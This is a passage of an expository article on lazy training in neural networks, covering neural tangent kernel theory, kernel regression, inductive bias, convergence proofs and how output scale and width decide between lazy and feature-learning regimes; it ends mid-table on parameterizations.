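# Lazy training of neural networks: when learned features stay effectively linear, and what inductive bias they keep

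## Features, kernels and two meanings of "linear"

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function reproduces a set of examples. In lazy training, the network fits its data while its internal weights barely move. It then behaves like a much older and simpler kind of model, a weighted sum of fixed features of the input. When the weights move further, the features themselves change, and researchers call this the rich regime, or feature learning. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) describes the contrast as one between learning without changing internal features and learning features relevant to the task.

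Much of the mathematical theory of neural networks covers the lazy regime because linear models are easy to analyze, but many researchers credit deep learning's practical success to learned features. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) warns that a theorem about lazy training may explain why a wide network converges without explaining feature learning. How much of the theory applies to a given network therefore depends on how far its features move during training and what that movement accomplishes.

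### A two-layer network and its training

The smallest network that shows the difference has two layers:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x) = Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x)

The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each of the N hidden units has its own list of d weights, wᵢ, and the inner product wᵢ·x is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. The unit then applies a nonlinear activation function σ to this number. A common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network multiplies each unit's result by an output weight aᵢ and adds up the products. The number of hidden units, N, is the width of the network, which has N(d + 1) parameters in total. Without σ, the network would be a linear function of x, however many units it had.

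Training starts from random weights. Given n examples, each an input xⱼ with its label yⱼ, the training error is the average squared difference between f(xⱼ) and yⱼ. Gradient descent computes the slope of this error with respect to each parameter, moves every parameter a small step downhill, and repeats. The goal is a low test error, which is the same average over examples not used in training.

Because the weights wᵢ sit inside σ and the aᵢ multiply the result, the training error is a complicated function of the parameters and may have more than one local minimum. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, note that gradient descent nevertheless tends to get close to the lowest possible error. They conjecture that this happens because a network with more parameters than examples has many settings that fit the data perfectly, and one of them usually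 lies near the random starting point.

### From hidden activations to a kernel

The outputs of the hidden units form a list of N numbers,

φ(x) = (σ(w₁·x), …, σ(w_N·x)),

and the network's output is the inner product of this list with the output weights, a·φ(x). The function φ is a feature map: it turns an input into the list of numbers over which a linear predictor is fitted.

In the random features model, we draw the hidden weights wᵢ at random, keep them fixed, and train only the last layer. The training error is then a quadratic function of the aᵢ with no local minima other than the global minimum, which ordinary least squares finds. Such a model can be fairly accurate. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, trained a convolutional network on MNIST images of handwritten digits. Training only the last layer gave 96.8% test accuracy,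 against 99.1% for training every layer. When every layer is trained, the wᵢ change together with the aᵢ, and as *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2021) observes, the feature map is then no longer clearly separate from the coefficients.

A feature map φ also defines a kernel, K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), which compares two inputs and is large when their features are similar. A network's conjugate kernel uses the activations of the last hidden layer as features, while its neural tangent kernel uses the gradients of the output with respect to all the parameters.

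To fit a linear predictor b·φ(x), ridge regression picks the coefficients b that minimize

Σ (yⱼ − b·φ(xⱼ))² + λ‖b‖²,

where ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients and the constant λ sets the penalty on large ones. Solving this directly means solving one equation for each feature. A little algebra turns it into a problem with one equation for each example, and the prediction becomes

f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

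Here K is the n-by-n table of kernel values between training inputs, I is the identity matrix, y is the list of labels, and k(x) lists the kernel values between the new input x and each training input. We solve n linear equations for the n coefficients c = (K + λI)⁻¹y, then predict with c₁K(x, x₁) + … + c_nK(x, x_n). This method, called kernel ridge regression, gives exactly the same predictions as ridge regression on the features.

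The formula depends on the features only through their inner products, so there can be infinitely many features as long as the kernel is computable. This makes the method useful for very wide networks. When the hidden weights are random and the kernel is divided by N, each kernel value is an average over hidden units. As the width grows, this average converges to a fixed number by the law of large numbers, and the random features model becomes kernel ridge regression with a kernel that no longer depends on the random draw.

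For example, if the input is a single number x with features x and x², the kernel is K(x, x′) = xx′ + x²x′². With one training example, y = 1 at x = 1, the table K has the single entry 2, and the formula gives the prediction (x + x²)/(2 + λ). As the penalty λ approaches zero, the prediction approaches (x + x²)/2, which passes through the training point.

### Inductive bias

If we add a second example, y = 0 at x = 0, the functions x and x² both fit the two points exactly. At x = 2, the first gives 2 and the second gives 4, and we can't choose between them from the training data alone. Inductive bias is what makes a learner prefer one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Every method that makes predictions away from its training points has such a bias, which helps when it suits the task.

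When a model is a weighted sum of fixed features, gradient descent converges to the perfect fit closest to its starting point. Misiakiewicz and Montanari present this as the simplest case of implicit regularization, a preference for simple solutions that comes from the training algorithm. In the toy case, starting from zero, the coefficients of x and x² must add up to 1, and the closest such pair is one half each, which predicts 3 at x = 2. Replacing the feature x² with 10x² leaves the data and the set of functions the model can express unchanged. But the closest fit is now x/101 + 100x²/101, which is almost x² and predicts about 3.98 at x = 2.

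So the bias of such a model depends on the relative sizes of its features as well as on which features it has. Changing the learning rate of one layer relative to another has a similar effect. More generally, a kernel decomposes into independent patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that measures its strength. A kernel method favours the patterns with large eigenvalues, as Nam and colleagues explain, and it generalizes better when those patterns describe the target function well. The inductive bias of a lazy network is therefore that of its kernel before training.

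### Linear in what?

The toy model θ₁x + θ₂x² is linear in its parameters but not in its input, because doubling both coefficients doubles the output and doubling x does not. A model is linear in its parameters when its output is a weighted sum of fixed features, which may be any nonlinear functions of the input. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified models of neural network training, defines linear models this way, and lazy training is linear in the same sense.

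Linearity in the inputs is a much stricter condition, met when the fitted predictor does no better than the best linear function of the raw input. Suppose the data are the three points x = −1, 0 and 1, with labels given by x². The best straight line through them is flat, at height 2/3, and has an average squared error of 2/9. The toy model fits all three points exactly with θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1, although it is linear in its parameters. A proof that a network trains lazily therefore does not show that the network is limited to linear functions of its input.

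The two meanings of "linear" can still coincide in high dimensions. Misiakiewicz and Montanari consider inputs spread evenly over a sphere in high dimension d and a broad class of kernels that depend only on the inner product of two inputs, including the tangent kernels of fully connected networks. With up to about d^1.99 examples, kernel ridge regression fits only the linear part of the target, even though the kernel's features are nonlinear. This limit comes from the amount of data relative to the dimension. Under Gaussian equivalence, a related result, nonlinear features give the same error as a noisy linear model of the inputs.

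*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) mentions a third claim, familiar from interpretability research, that human-interpretable concepts correspond to directions in a network's activation space. This claim concerns the geometry of a representation and does not determine whether the output is linear in the parameters or whether the predictor is linear in the inputs.

### Two definitions of feature learning

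Most theoretical work defines feature learning as change in a kernel. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, formally state the usual definition, that a network learns features if, from some point in training onwards, its empirical tangent kernel (the one computed for the actual finite network) stays more than some fixed distance from its initial value. A parallel definition applies to the last hidden layer, and so to the conjugate kernel. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, adopt change in the tangent kernel as their "operational definition", and note in a footnote that other definitions are possible but that this change is at least a necessary condition.

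The other definition asks for improvement: the kernel must come to match the task better than it did. One common measure is kernel–target alignment,

A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²),

where yᵀKy adds up yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of examples, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The value is 1 when the kernel's similarities are exactly proportional to the products of the labels. It can depend on how one trains: *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports that, across different architectures, larger learning rates leave the final tangent kernel with higher alignment.

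*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) defines feature learning more strictly. The kernel must have changed by an amount that does not vanish as the sample grows. The target must also lie almost entirely along leading directions of the new kernel that are few compared with the number of examples, and the final predictor must be able to exploit this. The definition excludes a method whose features suited the task from the start, because that method has used good features without learning any.

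A kernel can change without improving. In the earlier example with features x and x², suppose the training points are −1 and 1, and both labels are 1 because the target is x². The kernel table has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and its alignment with the labels is about 0.71. If training shrinks the feature x to zero, every entry becomes 1 and the alignment rises to 1. If training shrinks x² to zero instead, the diagonal entries become 1, the others become −1, and the alignment falls to 0. Every entry moves by exactly one unit in both cases, so a measure of distance from the initial kernel gives the same value for the best possible change and the worst.

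Nam and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with a negligible learning rate and heavy weight decay, a standard penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. Similarity between the initial and final conjugate kernels, on a scale where 1 means no change, fell to 0.20, but test accuracy stayed at 10%, which is chance level for ten digits. The setting is artificial, but it shows that kernel distance alone is not evidence of learning.

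Shuffled labels are a harder test, because the network fits its training data but can learn nothing that carries over to new images. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Göring and colleagues found that the amount of change in the tangent kernel did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. On a family of synthetic functions, the measure did separate the two from around 3,000 examples onward, but rescaling the network's output removed the difference and left the test error largely unchanged. Nam and colleagues measure richness on a scale from 0 (richest) to 1, based on how few features the last layer needs. A residual network on CIFAR-10 scored 0.031 with true labels, where its test accuracy was 95.0%, and 0.034 with fully shuffled labels, where its test accuracy was 9.5%.

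A kernel can become more aligned with the training labels even when those labels have been shuffled into noise, so a rise in alignment counts as an improvement only if it holds on examples outside the training set.

Learning features can even hurt generalization. In another experiment, Nam and colleagues wrote the correct label of each MNIST image into its first ten pixels during training, then put random labels there at test time. A four-layer network with all layers trained came to rely on the written labels and generalized poorly. The same network with only its last layer trained, which is a random features model, relied on the whole image and did better. Both the written label and the image predicted the correct answer during training, so each network's inductive bias determined which it relied on, and the bias of the fixed features happened to be safer. Nam and colleagues designed the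 task to produce this result, so it is weak evidence of how often feature learning does harm on ordinary data.

Several questions about a particular network need to be tested separately. Does the linearized network, the first-order approximation around the starting weights, still predict what the real network does, and has the kernel stayed close to its initial value? If so, does the fitted predictor still beat the best linear function of the raw input? If the kernel has moved, does the new kernel give lower error on new data than the initial one?

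## How a wide network comes to train as a linear model in its parameters

A neural network is nonlinear in its parameters because its hidden weights are inside the activation function. But any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough region, and a sufficiently wide network can fit its training data while its parameters stay within such a region.

Let θ be the list of all the parameters and θ₀ their random starting values. The first-order Taylor expansion of the output around θ₀ is

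f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) contains the slope of the output with respect to each parameter. The right-hand side is the linearized network. It is the starting function f(x; θ₀) plus a weighted sum of fixed features, where the features are the slopes at θ₀ and the coefficients are the changes in the parameters from θ₀.

The linearized network is linear in its parameters but usually nonlinear in its inputs, because these features depend on x through the activation function. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, contrast this with a deep network without activation functions, which is linear in its inputs but not in its parameters because its weight matrices multiply one another.

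The tangent kernel is the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ). *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it under that name and showed that it governs how the network's predictions change during training.

### From gradient descent to a linear equation

The derivation is simplest for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Take half the sum of squared errors, ½Σ(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)², as the loss. Each parameter moves against its slope:

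dθ/dt = −Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) ∇f(xⱼ; θ).

By the chain rule, the prediction at any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x; θ)·dθ/dt = −Σ K(x, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ).

An error on example j therefore moves the prediction at x in proportion to K(x, xⱼ). If f is now the list of predictions on the training examples, with the labels y and the kernel table K as before, the equations for those examples become

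df/dt = −K(f − y).

This equation is exact for a differentiable network of any width, as long as we recompute K from the current weights. The approximation comes in when we hold K constant. The equation is then linear in f, and its solution is

f(t) = y + e^(−Kt)(f(0) − y).

The matrix exponential e^(−Kt) shrinks the error along each eigenvector of K by a factor of e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue, so patterns in the labels along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues take longer to fit. If every eigenvalue is positive, the training error goes to zero.

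The same calculation gives the final prediction at a new input:

f(x) → f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀).

Here f₀(x) is the initial output at x, and f₀ lists the initial outputs on the training examples. This is the earlier formula for kernel ridge regression with no penalty, applied to the initial residuals y − f₀. In the limit of infinite width, the initial output averages to zero over random initializations and K is the same for all of them, so the average prediction is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, which is plain kernel regression.

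In the toy model with features x and x², trained on the single example y = 1 at x = 1, K(1, 1) = 2. If the coefficients start at zero, the solution gives a prediction of 1 − e^(−2t) at x = 1. Since K(2, 1) = 6, the prediction at x = 2 rises three times as fast, as 3(1 − e^(−2t)), and approaches 3, the value found earlier.

### The tangent kernel of a two-layer network

For a network with m hidden units, write

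f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣσ(wᵣ·x).

The sum has m terms of random sign, so its typical size is √m, and the prefactor brings the initial output back to an ordinary size. (Other prefactors are possible, and some of them let features move at any width.) The slopes are

∂f/∂aᵣ = σ(wᵣ·x)/√m and ∂f/∂wᵣ = aᵣσ′(wᵣ·x)x/√m,

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Multiplying the slopes at x by those at x′ and adding them up gives the kernel in two parts:

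K(x, x′) = (1/m) Σ σ(wᵣ·x)σ(wᵣ·x′) + (x·x′)(1/m) Σ aᵣ²σ′(wᵣ·x)σ′(wᵣ·x′).

The output weights contribute the part with σ, which is the conjugate kernel divided by m and would be the whole kernel if we trained only the last layer. The hidden weights contribute the part with σ′. For a ReLU, σ′ is 1 when a unit is active and 0 otherwise, so with output weights of ±1 the hidden-layer part equals x·x′ times the fraction of units active on both inputs.

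Both parts are averages over hidden units, and for a ReLU their infinite-width limits have closed forms. With Gaussian starting weights and two inputs of length 1 separated by an angle γ, the hidden-layer part tends to (π − γ) cos γ / (2π). *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) uses this formula to study training. The last-layer part tends to (sin γ + (π − γ) cos γ) / (2π). Each part equals 1/2 for identical inputs. At 60 degrees, the hidden-layer part is about 0.17 and the last-layer part about 0.30. Neither is proportional to cos γ, the inner product of the raw inputs, so regression with this kernel can fit nonlinear functions of the input.

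For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues compute the infinite-width kernel one layer at a time:

K_new = K_old · S′ + S.

S is the conjugate kernel of the top hidden layer, plus a constant for the bias terms, and accounts for learning in the output weights. K_old is the tangent kernel of the network below, and S′ is the average product of the activation function's slopes at the two inputs. The product K_old S′ accounts for learning in all the lower layers, so these layers help to fit the data even though their activations hardly change.

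### Why width freezes the kernel

Infinite width removes the kernel's randomness at initialization, by the law of large numbers, and stops the kernel from changing during training. The *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) treat these as separate results.

The kernel barely changes in a wide network because each weight needs to move only slightly. Suppose m = 10,000, so that 1/√m = 0.01, and the starting weights have size about 1. Each slope is then about 0.01. To raise the output by 1 with a single weight, that weight would have to move by about 100. But if 10,000 weights each move by 0.01 in the helpful direction, the output rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, and each weight changes by only about 1% of its size. The kernel is an average of terms that each depend on one unit's weights, so it also changes by only about 1%. With 100 hidden units, the same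 calculation gives changes of about 10%.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, attribute the effect to small second derivatives, since a model's tangent kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its parameters. Their simplest example has a smooth activation, a single number as input, and output weights fixed at ±1. The second derivative with respect to two different hidden weights is zero, and the second derivative with respect to a single weight wᵣ is ±σ″(wᵣx)x²/√m. If σ″x² is at most 1 in absolute value, the second-order term of the Taylor expansion for the move above is at most ½ × 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01² = 0.005 in absolute value, compared with a first-order term of 1.

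Liu and colleagues also argue that the kernel freezes because the curvature along the way shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, and they dispute a common explanation that the weights hardly move. Each weight moves by 0.01, but all 10,000 together move a distance of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. This distance does not shrink as the network gets wider, because the full gradient has a length of order 1 at every width, so changing the output by 1 takes a move of about that length. They prove that the curvature shrinks at the same rate in deep networks, up to logarithmic factors, provided the output layer is linear.

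### Why the proof is not circular

The arithmetic above took for granted that the slopes stay near their initial values while the weights move, which is the very thing to be proved. Zhao calls the logic of such proofs "circular unless handled carefully". The clearest careful version is by Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. They study a two-layer ReLU network with output weights fixed at ±1 and inputs of length 1, and write λ₀ for the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel table. For a wide network, they show that the following hold with high probability:

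1. At initialization, the smallest eigenvalue of the network's own kernel table is at least ¾λ₀.
2. If no hidden unit's weight vector has moved further than a radius R, which is proportional to λ₀/n², the smallest eigenvalue is still above ½λ₀. The kernel changes only when a hidden unit switches on or off for some training input. A unit can switch only if its initial value of wᵣ·x was within R of zero, and few random units start that close.
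3. As long as the smallest eigenvalue stays above ½λ₀, the squared training error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t). The speed of each weight vector is at most proportional to the remaining error, so the total distance it travels is finite. That distance is at most R′, which is of order √n‖y − f(0)‖/(λ₀√m).

Kernel stability thus depends on small movement, and the bound on movement depends on kernel stability. The argument still works because R′ shrinks as the width m grows while R does not depend on m, so a large enough m makes R′ smaller than R. If some weight vector ever reached distance R, there would be a first moment when this happened. Until then every weight vector would be within R, so the kernel would be stable and the bound on movement would apply. But that bound keeps every weight vector within R′, which is less than R, a contradiction. So no weight vector ever reaches R, and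 the kernel stays stable throughout training.

For gradient descent with finite steps, Du and colleagues replace the argument about the first moment with induction, showing that the bounds for all the steps so far imply the bound for the next one. Lee and colleagues extend this approach to deep networks with smooth activations. They bound how quickly the gradients change as the weights move, instead of counting the units that switch.

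The result concerns fitting the training data, not generalization. Du and colleagues checked it on 1,000 random inputs with random labels, so there was no pattern to learn. Wider networks still converged faster, and fewer of their units switched.

### The two theorems and their experiments

Jacot and colleagues proved that the tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any fixed depth converges at initialization to a fixed kernel as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity, one layer after another. This limit depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. If the activation function also has a bounded second derivative, the kernel stays at that limit for any fixed length of training with squared loss.

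They also proved that, for distinct inputs on a sphere and any non-polynomial activation function, the limiting kernel of a network with at least one hidden layer has only positive eigenvalues. The limiting network can therefore fit any labels on those inputs.

Jacot and colleagues compared finite networks with the infinite-width limit. They trained four-layer ReLU networks for 200 steps on the function x₁x₂, using ten random initializations at each of two widths. At width 500, the kernel varied between initializations and grew noticeably during training, while at width 10,000 it stayed almost fixed. The fitted functions approached their limit at smaller widths than the kernel. After 1,000 steps on four points of a circle, networks of width 50 and width 1,000 both gave a spread of functions close to the theoretical prediction.

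Another test used 512 MNIST digits and a target that differed from the initial function by one eigenvector of the kernel. If the kernel stayed fixed during training, the network's function would move to this target in a straight line, and wider networks deviated less from that line. Narrow networks appeared to converge faster, perhaps because their kernels grew, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

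The 2018 theorem gives no rate of convergence and covers only a fixed training time. Lee and colleagues proved that, for gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, the outputs of a network of width m and its linearization differ by at most order 1/√m at all training times, with high probability. The change in the kernel obeys the same bound, so quadrupling the width halves both bounds.

Their measurements were often better than the guarantee. In ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps, the relative change in the kernel fell nearly as 1/m. They also trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 to tell horses from planes in 256 CIFAR-10 images, and compared it with the solution of the linear equation. The outputs, individual weights and losses of the two followed nearly the same curves. The linear equation predicted the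 network's training more accurately with the network's own initial kernel than with the infinite-width kernel. This fits the measured rate, because a finite kernel's random deviation from the infinite-width kernel is of order 1/√m, larger than its movement during training.

Lee and colleagues also trained 100 networks of width 8,192 from different starting weights. The mean and variance of their predictions followed the theory throughout training. The final variance differed noticeably from that of exact Bayesian inference with an infinitely wide network. In the infinite-width limit, training all the layers generally does not produce the Bayesian variance, although training only the last layer does.

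The most realistic comparison used a wide residual network, a convolutional network common in computer vision, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Lee and colleagues trained the network and its linearization separately, using small batches and momentum, and again found close agreement between them. However, the network had 1,024 channels in every layer, and across their experiments they chose learning rates small enough to approximate gradient flow. The result shows that a realistic architecture can train lazily on a full dataset, but not whether networks with ordinary widths and learning rates do.

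The network and its linearization agreed less closely under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With this loss, some outputs keep growing for as long as training continues, which greatly widens any existing gap between the two.

### When the conditions fail

**Width against sample size.** The proof by Du and colleagues needs a width of order n⁶/λ₀⁴, with a further factor for the allowed probability of failure. For 1,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸, far more units than anyone could train. They used simple probability bounds and expected better ones to reduce the required width. Experiments by Lee and colleagues also suggest that much smaller widths are enough, since 2,048 worked well for 256 examples. But larger datasets do need wider networks. The gap between the network and its linearization grew as Lee and colleagues increased the dataset from 32 to 4,096 examples, and shrank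 when they widened the network. At any finite width the kernel is partly random and drifts during training, and *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) adapts a method from quantum field theory to calculate the corrections.

The required width also depends on the data through λ₀, which Du and colleagues show is positive if no two inputs are parallel. If two inputs are identical, λ₀ is zero and the network cannot fit different labels to them. If two inputs are nearly identical, λ₀ is small, and each halving of λ₀ multiplies the required width by 16.

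Both theorems keep the depth fixed while the width grows. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let both the depth L and the width m of a ReLU network grow. They measure the randomness of K(x, x) by dividing the mean of its square by the square of its mean, a ratio that equals 1 when K(x, x) is not random. Up to constant factors, this ratio grows as e^(5L/m). The exponential is about 1.05 for 10 layers of width 1,000, but about 148 for 100 layers of width 100, so two random initializations of the deeper network can have very different kernels.

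The kernel of such a network also changes during training. Relative to its size, the average change in K(x, x) after one gradient step on a single example is proportional to (L²/md)e^(5L/m), where d is the input dimension. This relative change goes to zero when only the width grows, but not when depth, width and input dimension grow in proportion. Hanin and Nica conclude that such networks can learn features that depend on the data. They do not show that the new features are better, and they note that training becomes numerically unstable unless L/m is fairly small.

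The scale of the initial weights also affects whether the kernel stays constant during training. In *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022) study ReLU networks whose depth is comparable to their width. They distinguish an ordered phase, with small initial weights, from a chaotic phase, with large ones. The kernel's randomness grows exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase and on the boundary between the two, but not in the ordered phase. The kernel of such a deep network can stay constant during training only in the ordered phase.

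When the kernel is frozen, each gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the error along a kernel eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. If ηλ is greater than 2, the error changes sign and grows at every step. In the toy model with K = 2, a learning rate of 1.1 multiplies the error by −1.2 at each step, so the predictions diverge. Lee and colleagues prevent this divergence by requiring η to be below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel.

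A real network can converge at a learning rate that would make its linearization diverge. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) describes how, just above the critical rate, the loss rises at first and the kernel shrinks, until ηλ falls to about 2 and training converges. The kernel shrinks by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows, so the linear approximation fails even for very wide networks. The shrinking takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the width, so it does not appear in an analysis that fixes the number of steps and then sends the width to infinity. In practice it usually happens within the first 100 or so steps.

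**A linear output layer.** If we pass the output f of a wide network with tangent kernel K through a nonlinear function ψ, the new tangent kernel is ψ′(f(x))ψ′(f(x′))K(x, x′). Training has to change f by an amount of order 1, so the factors ψ′ change appreciably even if K is frozen. Liu and colleagues prove that the kernel of such a network does not become constant at any width. They also construct wide networks with a nonlinear output for which gradient descent provably reaches zero training error while the kernel changes substantially, so fitting the training data is not evidence that a network trained lazily. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network, even a linear one, generally also keeps the kernel from becoming constant, because the output then depends on a few units instead of an average over many.

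## What decides whether training stays lazy

Width alone does not decide whether training is lazy, since a wide network can learn features and a model with a single parameter can train lazily. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that laziness comes from the scale of a model's output. They attributed the laziness of wide networks to the usual prefactor of one over the square root of the width, which implicitly sets a large scale. Their argument covers any smooth model whose output starts at zero, neural network or not.

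### The output scale

Suppose we multiply a model's output by a constant α, the output scale. With a larger α, the parameters need to move less to change the output by a given amount, so the model stays closer to its linearization in the parameters.

The one-parameter model f = α(w² − 1) shows the effect exactly. Training starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and the target is 1. The slope at the start is 2α, so the linearized model is 2α(w − 1), which reaches the target at w = 1 + 1/(2α). The real model's output there is 1 + 1/(4α), an overshoot of 1/(4α). The real model fits the target when w² = 1 + 1/α. By then its tangent kernel, which is the squared slope 4α²w², has grown by the fraction 1/α. With α = 1, the overshoot is 25% and the kernel grows by 100%. With α = 100, the figures are 0.25% and 1%.

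Chizat and colleagues derive a general criterion by comparing two relative changes over one small gradient step: the fall in the loss and the change in the model's gradient. Training is lazy when the loss falls by a much larger fraction than the gradient changes. For squared error, this holds when

κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here ‖f₀ − y‖ is the size of the initial error, and Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, taken at the start. Multiplying the model by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so the ratio ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖² falls as 1/α. In the example, κ = 1/(2α). A small κ is enough for lazy training, but training can also be lazy when κ is large.

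The output has to start at or near zero so that the initial error does not grow with α. If we use f = αw² instead, the output starts at α. With α = 100, w has to fall from 1 to 0.1 for the output to reach the target of 1, and the kernel shrinks by 99%. A large α no longer helps, because κ stays near 1/2. Chizat and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the initial function from the output, or by initializing hidden units in pairs with equal hidden weights and opposite output weights.

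If a model's output starts at zero, then over any fixed training time its parameters provably move by at most order 1/α, and its outputs differ from those of its linearization by at most order 1/α. Here the loss is divided by α² so that training runs at a comparable speed for every α. For losses such as squared error, the bounds hold for all training times if the model has enough parameters to fit any small change in its outputs. With too few parameters, lazy training still converges, but possibly only to a local minimum, and a better fit may exist further from the starting weights than lazy training goes.

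The scale of the starting weights also affects whether training stays lazy. In a ReLU network with q layers and no bias terms, multiplying every starting weight by λ multiplies the output by λ^q. As long as the initial output stays bounded, this has the same effect on κ as multiplying α by λ^q. Doubling the starting weights of a three-layer network therefore multiplies its effective output scale by eight.

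The effect of width on laziness depends on the prefactor. For a two-layer network with h hidden units and a prefactor c in front of the sum over them, Chizat and colleagues show that the average κ is at most of order 1/√h + 1/(hc). With c = 1/√h, both terms equal 1/√h, so a wide enough network must be lazy. With c = 1/h, the second term is 1 at every width, so the bound no longer guarantees laziness. They also trained two-layer ReLU networks with each prefactor to imitate a network with three hidden units on 100-dimensional inputs. Wider networks became lazy and generalized poorly with c = 1/√h, while the test error of wide networks stayed close to zero with c = 1/h.

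### The first test on images

Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy training could explain the accuracy of image classifiers. They trained VGG-11, a widely used convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with values of α from 1 to 10 million. Accuracy fell substantially as α grew and then levelled off, as expected if the network had reached its linearized limit.

They then widened VGG-11 and a residual network seven- or eightfold and trained them with α = 10 million. After training, every ReLU unit was active on the same inputs as before. The lazy VGG-11 reached 61.7% test accuracy, against 89.7% with standard training, and the lazy residual network reached 56.7%, against 91.0%. Two earlier methods that fit a linear predictor to features fixed in advance had done better than both lazy networks, reaching 82.3% and 84.2%.

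Part of the gap comes from poor fitting. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on their own training images, although they had more than enough parameters to fit them all. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned linearized model, in which gradient descent fits some patterns extremely slowly. They also cite a linearized convolutional network, designed to avoid this problem, that reached 77.4%. Their experiment is good evidence that lazy training does not explain the accuracy of ordinary VGG and residual networks, but it exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by freezing the features.

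### Width and output scale together

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied the width h together with the output scale α, which ranged over eleven orders of magnitude. Their main experiments trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers, the usual 1/√h prefactor and a smooth activation function to sort 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images of clothing into two groups. They subtracted the initial output as above and approximated gradient flow with very small steps.

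As α increased, the test error moved from one level to another, at a different α for each width h. When Geiger and colleagues rescaled the errors and plotted them against α√h, the curves coincided. The relative change in the tangent kernel also depended only on α√h. It fell as 1/(α√h) in the lazy regime and more steeply, with a power of about 1.3, in the feature-learning regime. Cutting α tenfold therefore increases the kernel's change about tenfold in a lazy network and about twentyfold in one that is already learning features. ReLU networks, whose activation function has a kink, also have an intermediate range where the change falls only as 1/√α.

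Their explanation, which they present as a scaling argument and not a proof, compares two times. A lazy network fits its data in a time that does not depend on α or h. The inputs to its hidden units change at a speed proportional to 1/(α√h), so they take a time of about α√h to change appreciably. If α√h is 100, training ends long before the hidden units have changed much. If it is 0.01, the hidden units change early, while the output is still far too small to fit the labels. The weights must then keep growing until the output is large enough, and the kernel grows with them.

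Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, describe the change from one regime to the other as a smooth crossover. The transition depends on α√h, so widening a network at fixed α pushes it towards lazy training. An experiment that compares widths at fixed α may therefore be comparing two regimes. The regime with the lower error varied with the architecture and the dataset.

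### Three parameterizations

To keep α√h constant as a network widens, α has to shrink as 1/√h. Multiplying this by the usual prefactor of 1/√h gives 1/h, the prefactor of the mean-field parameterization. A parameterization is a set of rules for how a network's prefactors, starting weights and learning rates change with its size.

In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) classified a large family of these rules for fully connected networks. They also introduced the maximal-update parameterization, or µP, which extends the mean-field behaviour to networks of any fixed depth. The table gives the rules for stochastic gradient descent and omits factors that do not depend on width. Mean-field here refers to a network with one hidden layer.

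| Parameterization | Prefactor | Size of starting weights | Learning rate | Movement of hidden features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | 1/√h on every layer after the first | 1 | constant | order 1/√h, zero at infinite width |
| Mean-field | 1/h on the output layer | 1 | proportional to h | order 1 at any width |
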